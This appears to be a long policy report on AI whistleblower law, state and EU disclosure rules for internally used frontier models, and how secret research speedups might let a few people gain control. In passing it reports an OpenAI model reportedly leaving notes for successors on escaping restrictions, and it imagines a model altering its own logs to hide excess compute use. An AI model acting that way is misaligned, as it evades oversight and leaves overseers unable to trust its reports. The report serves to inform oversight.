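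SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger when no law has been broken. They must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That description might cover everyone in information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no such protection, although companies often hire them to test models.

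The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. An employee who has only seen some worrying test results would find it very hard to tell whether a risk meets this definition.

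The California Legislature's *SB 53* bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent these safety-related employees from making protected reports. This partly addresses the agreements criticized in the 2024 letter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must give the employee monthly updates and give quarterly summaries to officers and directors who are not accused in the report. A board with no access to a model could learn of a problem this way even if the chief executive never mentioned it.

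The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee may use the channel if she honestly believes what she reports, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. If her evidence is weak and the company finds out who she is, she could lose her job and have no claim under SB 53. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue in the billions. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

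The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect anyone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would need only a reasonable belief, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

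An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back, twice the pay she had lost, and compensation for other damage. The company could not make her give up these rights in a contract or take the dispute to private arbitration. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, still wants an explicit ban on agreements that discourage reports. A clause that can't be enforced can still frighten someone who doesn't know that.

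Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending on 5 November. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not agreed on the defence bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

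Senator Brian Schatz, one of the original co-sponsors, said after the Axios report in November that it was indefensible to wait until the following year. His own bill on the subject had been pending for eighteen months by then.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn through their work that somebody has broken EU law in certain fields, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, it protects family members. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this matters especially for AI, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry, so a company could punish one for what the other said. The Directive is also the only one of the three that protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it is of doubtful use to someone whose employer and job are in California.

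### An engineer with no broken law to report

Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer maintains the logs of an internal model. She notices that two executives have their own copy without safeguards and use it to plan how to gain influence over politicians and push out anyone at the company who might oppose them. She thinks they are using the company's most powerful tool for their own benefit, but as far as she knows, none of it is illegal.

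SB 53 would probably not protect her if she told the state attorney general. Even if her work on logs makes her one of the employees who may report catastrophic risks, this isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, act without human oversight or escape control, but this one is doing what two people tell it to do. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack or murder by a model at a person's direction falls outside the definition "no matter how large the scale". She could at least report those as violations of the law, whereas gaining influence is usually legal.

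She might find a violation in the company's public claims instead. If the company has published a claim that it monitors all internal use to prevent catastrophic harm, and the executives' copy has no monitoring, the claim may be materially misleading and therefore illegal. To argue this, she would have to know what the company has claimed and why her discovery contradicts it. If the company is listed on the stock market, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, might also protect her. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act can apply when a disclosure involves securities fraud, fraud against shareholders or breaches of the stock market regulator's rules. Anthropic's staff may have gained this option when the company went public in November. The engineer would still need to suspect fraud, and using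 a model selfishly isn't necessarily fraud.

The federal bill would help her more, but not in every case. A plan to gain secret control over parts of the government could plausibly be a substantial and specific danger to national security, and she could report it to any member of Congress. A plan to make the executives rich probably would not qualify. For plans between these two, much would depend on how specific her evidence was, and the executives might have kept the most revealing conversations out of the logs. She would have better protection in New York, where state law already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger and also covers contractors.

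The EU's whistleblower rules would cover a disclosure only if it concerned a breach, although an act that defeats the purpose of a rule can count as one. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

None of these laws changes the fact that few people could have seen what she saw. If only four people can read the executives' logs, anyone reading an anonymous report of what the logs show could narrow its source to those four.

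### Can leaks make lasting secrecy impossible?

The disclosures to Axios in November 2026 are good evidence for the optimistic view that somebody always talks. More than two dozen people described debates inside two companies that had strong reasons to keep them private, although no federal law protected the people who spoke.

A secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. If *n* people know a secret and each has the same small, independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a *p* of 1%, and for a *p* of 0.1% in case fear makes people ten times less likely to speak.

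| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

The percentages for individuals are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Fear has almost no effect on whether a secret lasts when 2,000 people share it, but a very large effect when 200 do. A secret among ten people will probably last the year either way. The true chance of a leak from a small group may be even lower, because leaders can choose people who are loyal to them or who would be in trouble if the secret came out. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, which is unrealistic. Staff who hear colleagues voice the same worry may find it easier to speak, which could help explain why so many talked to Axios at once.

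Leaks can also come late. IBTimes UK quotes the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to change in June. That is one person's impression, but if he is right, about five months passed between the first serious worries and the article. Sayidali and colleagues cite a case from another industry, Enron, where a "corporate code of silence" lasted until the company collapsed. Congress passed a whistleblower law afterwards.

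Staff also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in premarket trading on the day Axios published its article. One morning's trading doesn't prove that the article caused the fall, but employees who own shares can see that a damaging disclosure might cost them money.

The November sources mostly described things that many of their colleagues could also see, such as how models behaved in tests. No comparable leak has described what an AI company's leaders privately ask their best model to do. The leaders may ask for nothing improper, or very few people may be able to find out what they ask, so the absence of such leaks is weak evidence either way.

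The sources also spoke to journalists, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects. Both cover reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company. AIWI wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Without that protection, a cautious employee has to choose between telling an official who may not understand the problem and risking her job by telling a reporter.

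Congress could also question staff directly. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' planned investigations include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A subpoena would give employees a legal duty to answer, which is easier to explain to an employer than a decision to volunteer. But a committee has to know whom to call and what to ask. It could find the people behind the November disclosures fairly easily by questioning safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would have much more trouble finding the one engineer who had read two executives' logs.

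## What the law makes developers disclose

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to tell a public authority about the risks of their internal models, whether or not an employee has complained. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None requires a company to tell the public that an internal model exists. The European Union's AI Act might require more, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers internal models.

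Each of these laws creates disclosure duties, which require developers to tell a named audience certain facts by a certain time. Many of these duties apply only once a model is released, so they do little to prevent secrecy about models that are never released.

### What counts as deployment in California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, according to the full text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can include all of this in a system card. The duty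 doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company or that only outside testers have seen.

SB 53's definition of deployment covers more than general release. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview to repair software, which seems to count as deployment. SB 53 therefore probably required Anthropic to publish some account of the model's risks in April 2026, although a few pages of summaries would have been enough.

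A company's duties under SB 53 depend on how much computing it uses for training and how much revenue it has. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must report on internal use. Safe Superintelligence has nothing on sale, so it presumably falls below the revenue threshold and would not have to send California these reports, even though it plans to use its intermediate models only internally. If it trained a large enough model, it would have to report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

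### What California receives

The developer's safety framework is the only public document about internal use. It must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how the company protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Because these requirements cover only procedures, readers can't learn from the framework whether the company has an internal model.

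Every three months, a large developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own internal use of models and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. A company that chose to report once a year could use a model for eight months and retire it before the first summary was due, though the state might dispute that a yearly schedule was reasonable.

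The word "any" also gives companies leeway. Read closely, this provision requires a company to pass on summaries of the assessments it carries out, but it is the company's own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, that determines which assessments it must do. A company whose framework calls for few assessments will have few summaries to pass on. The summaries also need to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly, so a company could leave out how much faster its research is going, who has privileged access and what its executives ask the model to do.

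Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
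- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

Only the last can happen without harm to anyone. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best internal model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly, to include a theft that causes only a loss of property.

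Even the Hugging Face break-in was probably not reportable, as Transformer's commentator thought, because it injured nobody and the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The notes that an OpenAI model reportedly left for its successors come closer to being reportable, because they appeared in ordinary use and explained how to escape the company's restrictions. But OpenAI would decide, at least at first, whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

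SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see them. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read reports on internal use. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymous, combined figures on incidents. While considering the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as taking "a very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

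The penalties are light too. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The ban on misleading statements does not require a company to speak, so a company can answer every question about its internal models with "no comment" without breaking any rule.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* included a secrecy clause, that clause could override the developer's duty to report to California.

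### New York's register and Illinois' auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of SB 53, including its definition of deployment, but is stricter about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It must also submit summaries of internal use every quarter unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule.

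Before a large developer can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must also file a statement with the office that names the company, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The statement doesn't have to mention any model, so the public will learn which companies the law covers but nothing about the models they use internally.

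The office's power to write regulations could matter more than the register. It may consider extra requirements to report or publish information, so New York could require developers to disclose more about internal models without a new statute. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a Californian company could perhaps avoid it by keeping a model off its New York staff's computers. A further New York State Senate bill would bring in third-party verifiers.

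Illinois followed with its own law on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes Illinois as the third state to use the same basic template and lists a compulsory independent audit among the state's additions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, another firm's summary, gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

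The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the main part of the law, which includes the safety framework and the quarterly summaries of internal use. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

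This audit is the only duty in the three state laws that has someone outside both the company and the government examine how the company handles internal use, and then lets the public read the result. But it mainly checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company followed its framework perfectly even if the framework allows a risky practice. The company may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, for instance to protect trade secrets. Even here, the drafters seem to have had released models in mind, because the company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and it is unclear how long that is for a model that was never deployed.

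### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the AI Act doesn't, so whether the Act covers it depends on how broadly its general terms are interpreted. Stix and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that existing legal wording could cover internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises Pistillo's much longer commentary, calls the matter an open question and offers four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would apply.

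The first reading relies on the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. A developer would do this by giving its European staff an internal system. On the second reading, a company places a system "on the market" when it makes the system available for any business purpose in the EU, including its own. The third treats the developer's European staff, or a European developer, as "deployers" because they use the system. The fourth covers a system that runs abroad if people in the EU use its output.

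The first reading seems the most secure because it rests on a definition in the Act. The second is strained, since few people would say a company has put a tool on the market when it has kept the tool to itself. All four readings require some connection with Europe, so an American company that kept both its internal model and the model's output away from its European offices might avoid the Act altogether, much as OpenBrain keeps the EU uninformed in *AI 2027*.

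The Act's duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI *models*, but Article 2(1) mentions these only in connection with placing them on the market. The term "putting into service" applies to AI *systems*, which include the tools around a model. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Apollo Research thinks this covers most internal deployment, since a model can't do much useful work inside a company without tools and permissions.

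But recital 97 also contains the best argument for the other side. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties for models when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. For a model that automates research, the dispute is about whether that research is "essential". The company could say that the products it already sells serve its customers well. A regulator could answer that the next product would not exist without the model that designed it. The regulator's answer will become more convincing as AI does more of the research, because new products will depend more on the model.

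Article 2 has two exceptions for research, and Apollo Research reads both narrowly. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research argues that this exclusion ends when internal deployment begins. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo Research borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, where the term means small, controlled experiments that aren't aimed at a product. Under that definition, the exception would cover a model trained with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it, or one that simulates how a fruit fly walks, but not one that helps design next year's commercial model. The comparison with chemicals supports this reading but doesn't settle it, and Apollo Research concedes that the European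 Commission could choose a wider definition. Kwon and Casper also think that research to speed up commercial models falls outside the exception.

If the Act applies, its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out what signatories must disclose. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it places a model on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. No American state law requires a disclosure so directly relevant to AI research automation.

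Kwon and Casper doubt that the AI Office would receive such a detailed report for an internal model, because the report is due only when a model goes on the market. They expect the office to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with another part of their paper, where they accept that recital 97 treats most working internal models as if they were on the market. If that is right, the detailed report should be due for those models too, but the AI Office would have to decide whether it is.

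The Code's rules on incidents are clearer. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and Kwon and Casper say this includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model the company never releases. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description much better than it fits California's.

### Eight months of automated research

Suppose a Californian company with revenue in the billions also has offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin. From February to September 2028, staff in all four places use a new model to plan experiments and write training code. In May, the model alters its own logs to hide that it has used more computing power than allowed. The company later retires the model without releasing it.

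The company never has to publish a transparency report, because no third party uses the model. If it reports quarterly, each of the three states would receive about three summaries, which would have to cover catastrophic risk but not the speed of research.

In May the company has to decide whether the altered logs show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides that they do, it must notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If it decides that the model altered them only to get more computing power for a harmless experiment, it doesn't have to tell any state about the logs. An Illinois auditor might later question that decision, but only if the auditor learns of the incident.

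In Europe, the Dublin staff are the strongest reason the Act might apply. The company would probably argue that the model served purely internal processes, and resolving that dispute could take a long time.

| Law | What the company owes | Who hears, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Risk summaries; a report on the logs only if they qualify | Office of Emergency Services, quarterly or on the company's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Safety framework; anonymous yearly figures on incidents |
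| New York: RAISE Act | The same, and a statement for the register | Office in the Department of Financial Services, quarterly or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | The same, and the company's name on a list |
| Illinois: SB 315 | The same as in New York, and a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency, quarterly or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours, also to the attorney general | Safety framework; redacted audit report; anonymous yearly figures |
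| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed; perhaps a Model Report that covers use in research | AI Office; a Model Report would be due when the model counts as on the market | Probably nothing about this model |

Even in the strictest of these places, the public could go all eight months without learning that the model existed. The first published sign of it might be the redacted Illinois audit, which could appear in 2029 and doesn't have to name the model.

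### Three gaps in oversight

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. In all four, they found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to models used "extensively" inside a company, but neither defines the word, which could mean the number of users, the length of use or how far the company relies on the results. This gap matters somewhat less because the word appears only in the rules about the safety framework. The duty to send quarterly summaries applies to any internal use. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a larger gap because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that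 break the rules would never apply to a model that stays inside.

Another gap is that the laws call for assessments at fixed points, while internal systems can change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February and connects to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. A company can also turn one assessed model into several versions for different teams. By the next quarterly summary, the system may have changed again. The EU's Code deals with this better. Signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through access to new tools, though they still decide whether a change is material.

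The last gap is information asymmetry. To establish that a law applies, officials need facts such as the amount of computing power used in training, but they can't demand those facts until they have established that it applies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let them ask for a model's code, training data and weights, far more than California can ask for, but only once they knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper write that a company could run a powerful internal model for years with no way for the government to detect it unless an insider spoke or the company released the model. The government oversees other dangerous industries differently. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin.

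This circular problem is worst where officials must request information before companies disclose it. California's law partly avoids it by requiring companies to send summaries without being asked, and officials can use New York's register to see which companies should send them. Checking whether the summaries are true is still a problem, because the laws don't require test results or logs, and California's law provides no outside check. Illinois' law, which came after Kwon and Casper's paper, lets auditors look at the documents behind a summary. This narrows the gap they found, at least for companies that keep honest records.

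Apollo Research's reading of the AI Act is more optimistic, but it mostly concerns which models the Act covers. If European courts accepted all four of its arguments, the AI Office would have authority over many more internal models. The Office would still depend on developers to tell it when those models had changed and what they could do.

### Promises to governments

Voluntary arrangements could in principle cover what these laws leave out, but several of them also depend on a release. The executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days before a release, so there is no date to count back from if a company never plans one.

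Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tests by government bodies, such as the British institute's work on Mythos 5, can go deeper than a quarterly summary because the testers work with the model itself. But these tests depend on voluntary cooperation. When the White House asked developers in September to hold models back from the British testers, Britain had no statute it could use to require access.

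On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what Trump called "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could apply to an internal model from its first day of use. A board committee would be especially useful in a company where only the chief executive and a few colleagues can use the best model. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine.

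### What shareholders must be told

American securities law also requires companies with publicly traded shares to describe the main risks to their business in regular public reports. This requirement now applies to Anthropic as well as to Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. Such documents can reveal facts about unreleased models, as Anthropic's prospectus did when it disclosed the training delay.

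However, the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and companies have no general duty to publish every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate a central anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. A company that knows one of its internal models is unmonitored would therefore take a greater legal risk by telling investors that it monitors them all than by never mentioning monitoring.

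Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. If someone stole the weights of a leading developer's best model, the theft would very probably be material. The public could therefore learn of it within days, even though SB 53 would not require the company to report it to California. If a model deceived its monitors without costing the company much money, the incident would probably not be material, even if safety researchers found it more worrying than a theft.

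### What Congress might change

No federal law yet requires developers to report regularly to the government on their internal models. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the wider package could reach a vote in December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how the new Congress would approach AI. Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

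The proposal could strengthen or weaken oversight of internal models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have sent licensed auditors into each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems, and fined companies up to $1 million per day for each violation. That is considerably stronger than Illinois' yearly audit. But like the state laws, the draft tied public disclosure of a model's risks to the model's release. If a federal law replaced the state laws without its own version of the quarterly summaries, officials would lose the only reports on internal use that they now receive routinely.

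## Whether secrecy could let a few people gain control unnoticed

The gaps in these laws would matter most if a few people could use an internal model to gain power over everyone else before anybody was in a position to stop them. Stix and colleagues think this could happen. Their case depends on five premises:

1. A company's internal models can become far more capable than anything the public knows about.
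2. The company can turn that capability into economic, cyber or political power without releasing the models.
3. Only a few people direct what the models do.
4. Outsiders find out too late.
5. Boards, courts, legislatures and rivals can act only on what they know.

The conclusion requires all five to be true. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They aren't independent, because very fast AI research would widen the hidden lead, make the models more useful for gaining power, reduce the number of people involved and leave outsiders less time. People who expect research to become that fast should therefore consider the conclusion much more likely than this calculation implies, and those who don't should consider it less likely.

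### How much progress a silence hides

If a company stays silent for four months, outsiders miss four months of ordinary algorithmic progress at a progress multiplier of 1, eight months at 2 and 40 months at 10, by the same arithmetic as for the delays in *AI 2027*. An outsider who knows that companies tend to stay quiet for about four months can allow for the delay, but she can't see how fast the work is going. If she assumes the ordinary pace, she will underestimate progress by four months at a multiplier of 2 and by three years at 10.

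In an example, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. They then suppose that an internal model triples the company's rate of progress, and they put the new rate at 9x a year. At that rate, efficiency triples in six months (√9 = 3), so the company makes a year of ordinary progress in half the time.

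The algebra is right, but 9x a year is double the ordinary pace, not triple. The gains compound, so two ordinary years give 3 × 3 = 9 and three give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A company that tripled its pace would improve 27x a year and make a year's progress in four months. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the speedup in the example is smaller than the one described.

The table applies the same formula to a silence of four months.

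| Progress multiplier | Efficiency gain in a year | Ordinary progress hidden in four months | Efficiency gain hidden in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 4 months | 1.4x |
| 2 | 9x | 8 months | 2.1x |
| 3 | 27x | 12 months | 3x |
| 10 | 59,049x | 40 months | 39x |

A multiplier of 10 could hardly last a whole year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A year at a multiplier of 10 would bring more than 80 times that improvement, and there may not be that much left to find. Four months at that pace is more plausible, and would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to about $26 million.

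Estimates of ordinary progress range from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x for the whole process of building a model. The choice of estimate affects how much better the hidden model is calculated to be, but not how many months of ordinary progress it represents.

### How much AI speeds up research so far

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI was speeding up AI research by only a small factor. In a September system card, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The same month, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models to rate the work.

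These two findings can be reconciled. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speedup of about 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but leading a quarter of the research would not by itself come close to doubling its speed.

Experiments also hold research back, because they need chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. In their model, an input's share of the cost shows how strongly research responds to it. If AI made every researcher four times as productive but the company had no more chips, total research effort would therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.6 (4 to the power of one third).

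Cunningham and colleagues are mainly interested in whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research yields better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which the company finds further improvements by more than 1%. Rearranged into quantities that somebody could measure, the condition is:

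return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. The third factor is how much a more capable model raises a company's research productivity. For the three factors to multiply to 1, one extra point on the index has to raise productivity by about 15%, or 1 divided by 6.5.

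Nobody has measured this properly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point if spread over the 16 points. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

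The figure is an average over a period that began when the tools were of little use, so the most recent points may have been worth more. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

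Forecasters disagree about how likely a large speedup is. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different prediction from a large speedup, because such a system might still be slow or short of chips.

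A company can have a hidden lead without self-sustaining acceleration. With a steady multiplier of 2 on its rate of progress, each month of silence would hide two months of ordinary progress, while a self-sustaining loop would make the lead grow by itself. The multiplier at the leading developers is now probably between 1 and 2, so four months of silence hide four to eight months of ordinary progress. That is enough to mislead customers about how good the best models are, and perhaps to surprise officials responsible for cybersecurity, but it is hard to see how anybody could use it to take over a country.

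### Whether rivals and chips limit the lead

Close competition limits a company's lead much less when progress is fast than when it is slow. If two companies go through the same acceleration three months apart, the leader's advantage is worth about 30 months of ordinary progress once progress is 10 times its ordinary rate. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that developers with similar technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

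Rivals still make a takeover harder, because a few people with a powerful model have less of an advantage if several other groups have one nearly as good. Cheaper models, including those that anyone can download, may also be good enough for much of what defenders need, such as finding flaws in their own software. This protection is weaker if all the leading companies keep their best models secret. No single group would then dominate, but the public would be uninformed about all of them.

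The need for computing power limits how far a company can get ahead in secret, and can also reveal its lead. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could make most of its gains through software, without the new data centres and extra electricity that have so far alerted outsiders to big projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress in algorithms has mostly benefited models trained on a very large scale. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough computing power to exploit them. A company in that position would have to keep buying chips to stay ahead, and chip sellers, electricity suppliers and neighbours would notice.

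A company could therefore gain an enormous lead unnoticed only if better software can produce nearly all the progress. If chips are the main limit, the lead would be smaller or easier to see. A secretive company could free up chips for research without new construction by taking them away from its customers. An analyst could in principle notice that the company owned far more chips than its public models needed, but she would have to know how many people used those models and how much computing each answer took. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much of their research budgets developers spend on running AI models and found none.

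A lead may also grow in spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of its original level. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50%. The company then has to wait until somebody improves the other process, and a rival may catch up in the meantime.

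### Gaining power without a release

A company gains no power from a better model until it uses the model, and most of the ways it could do so leave traces.

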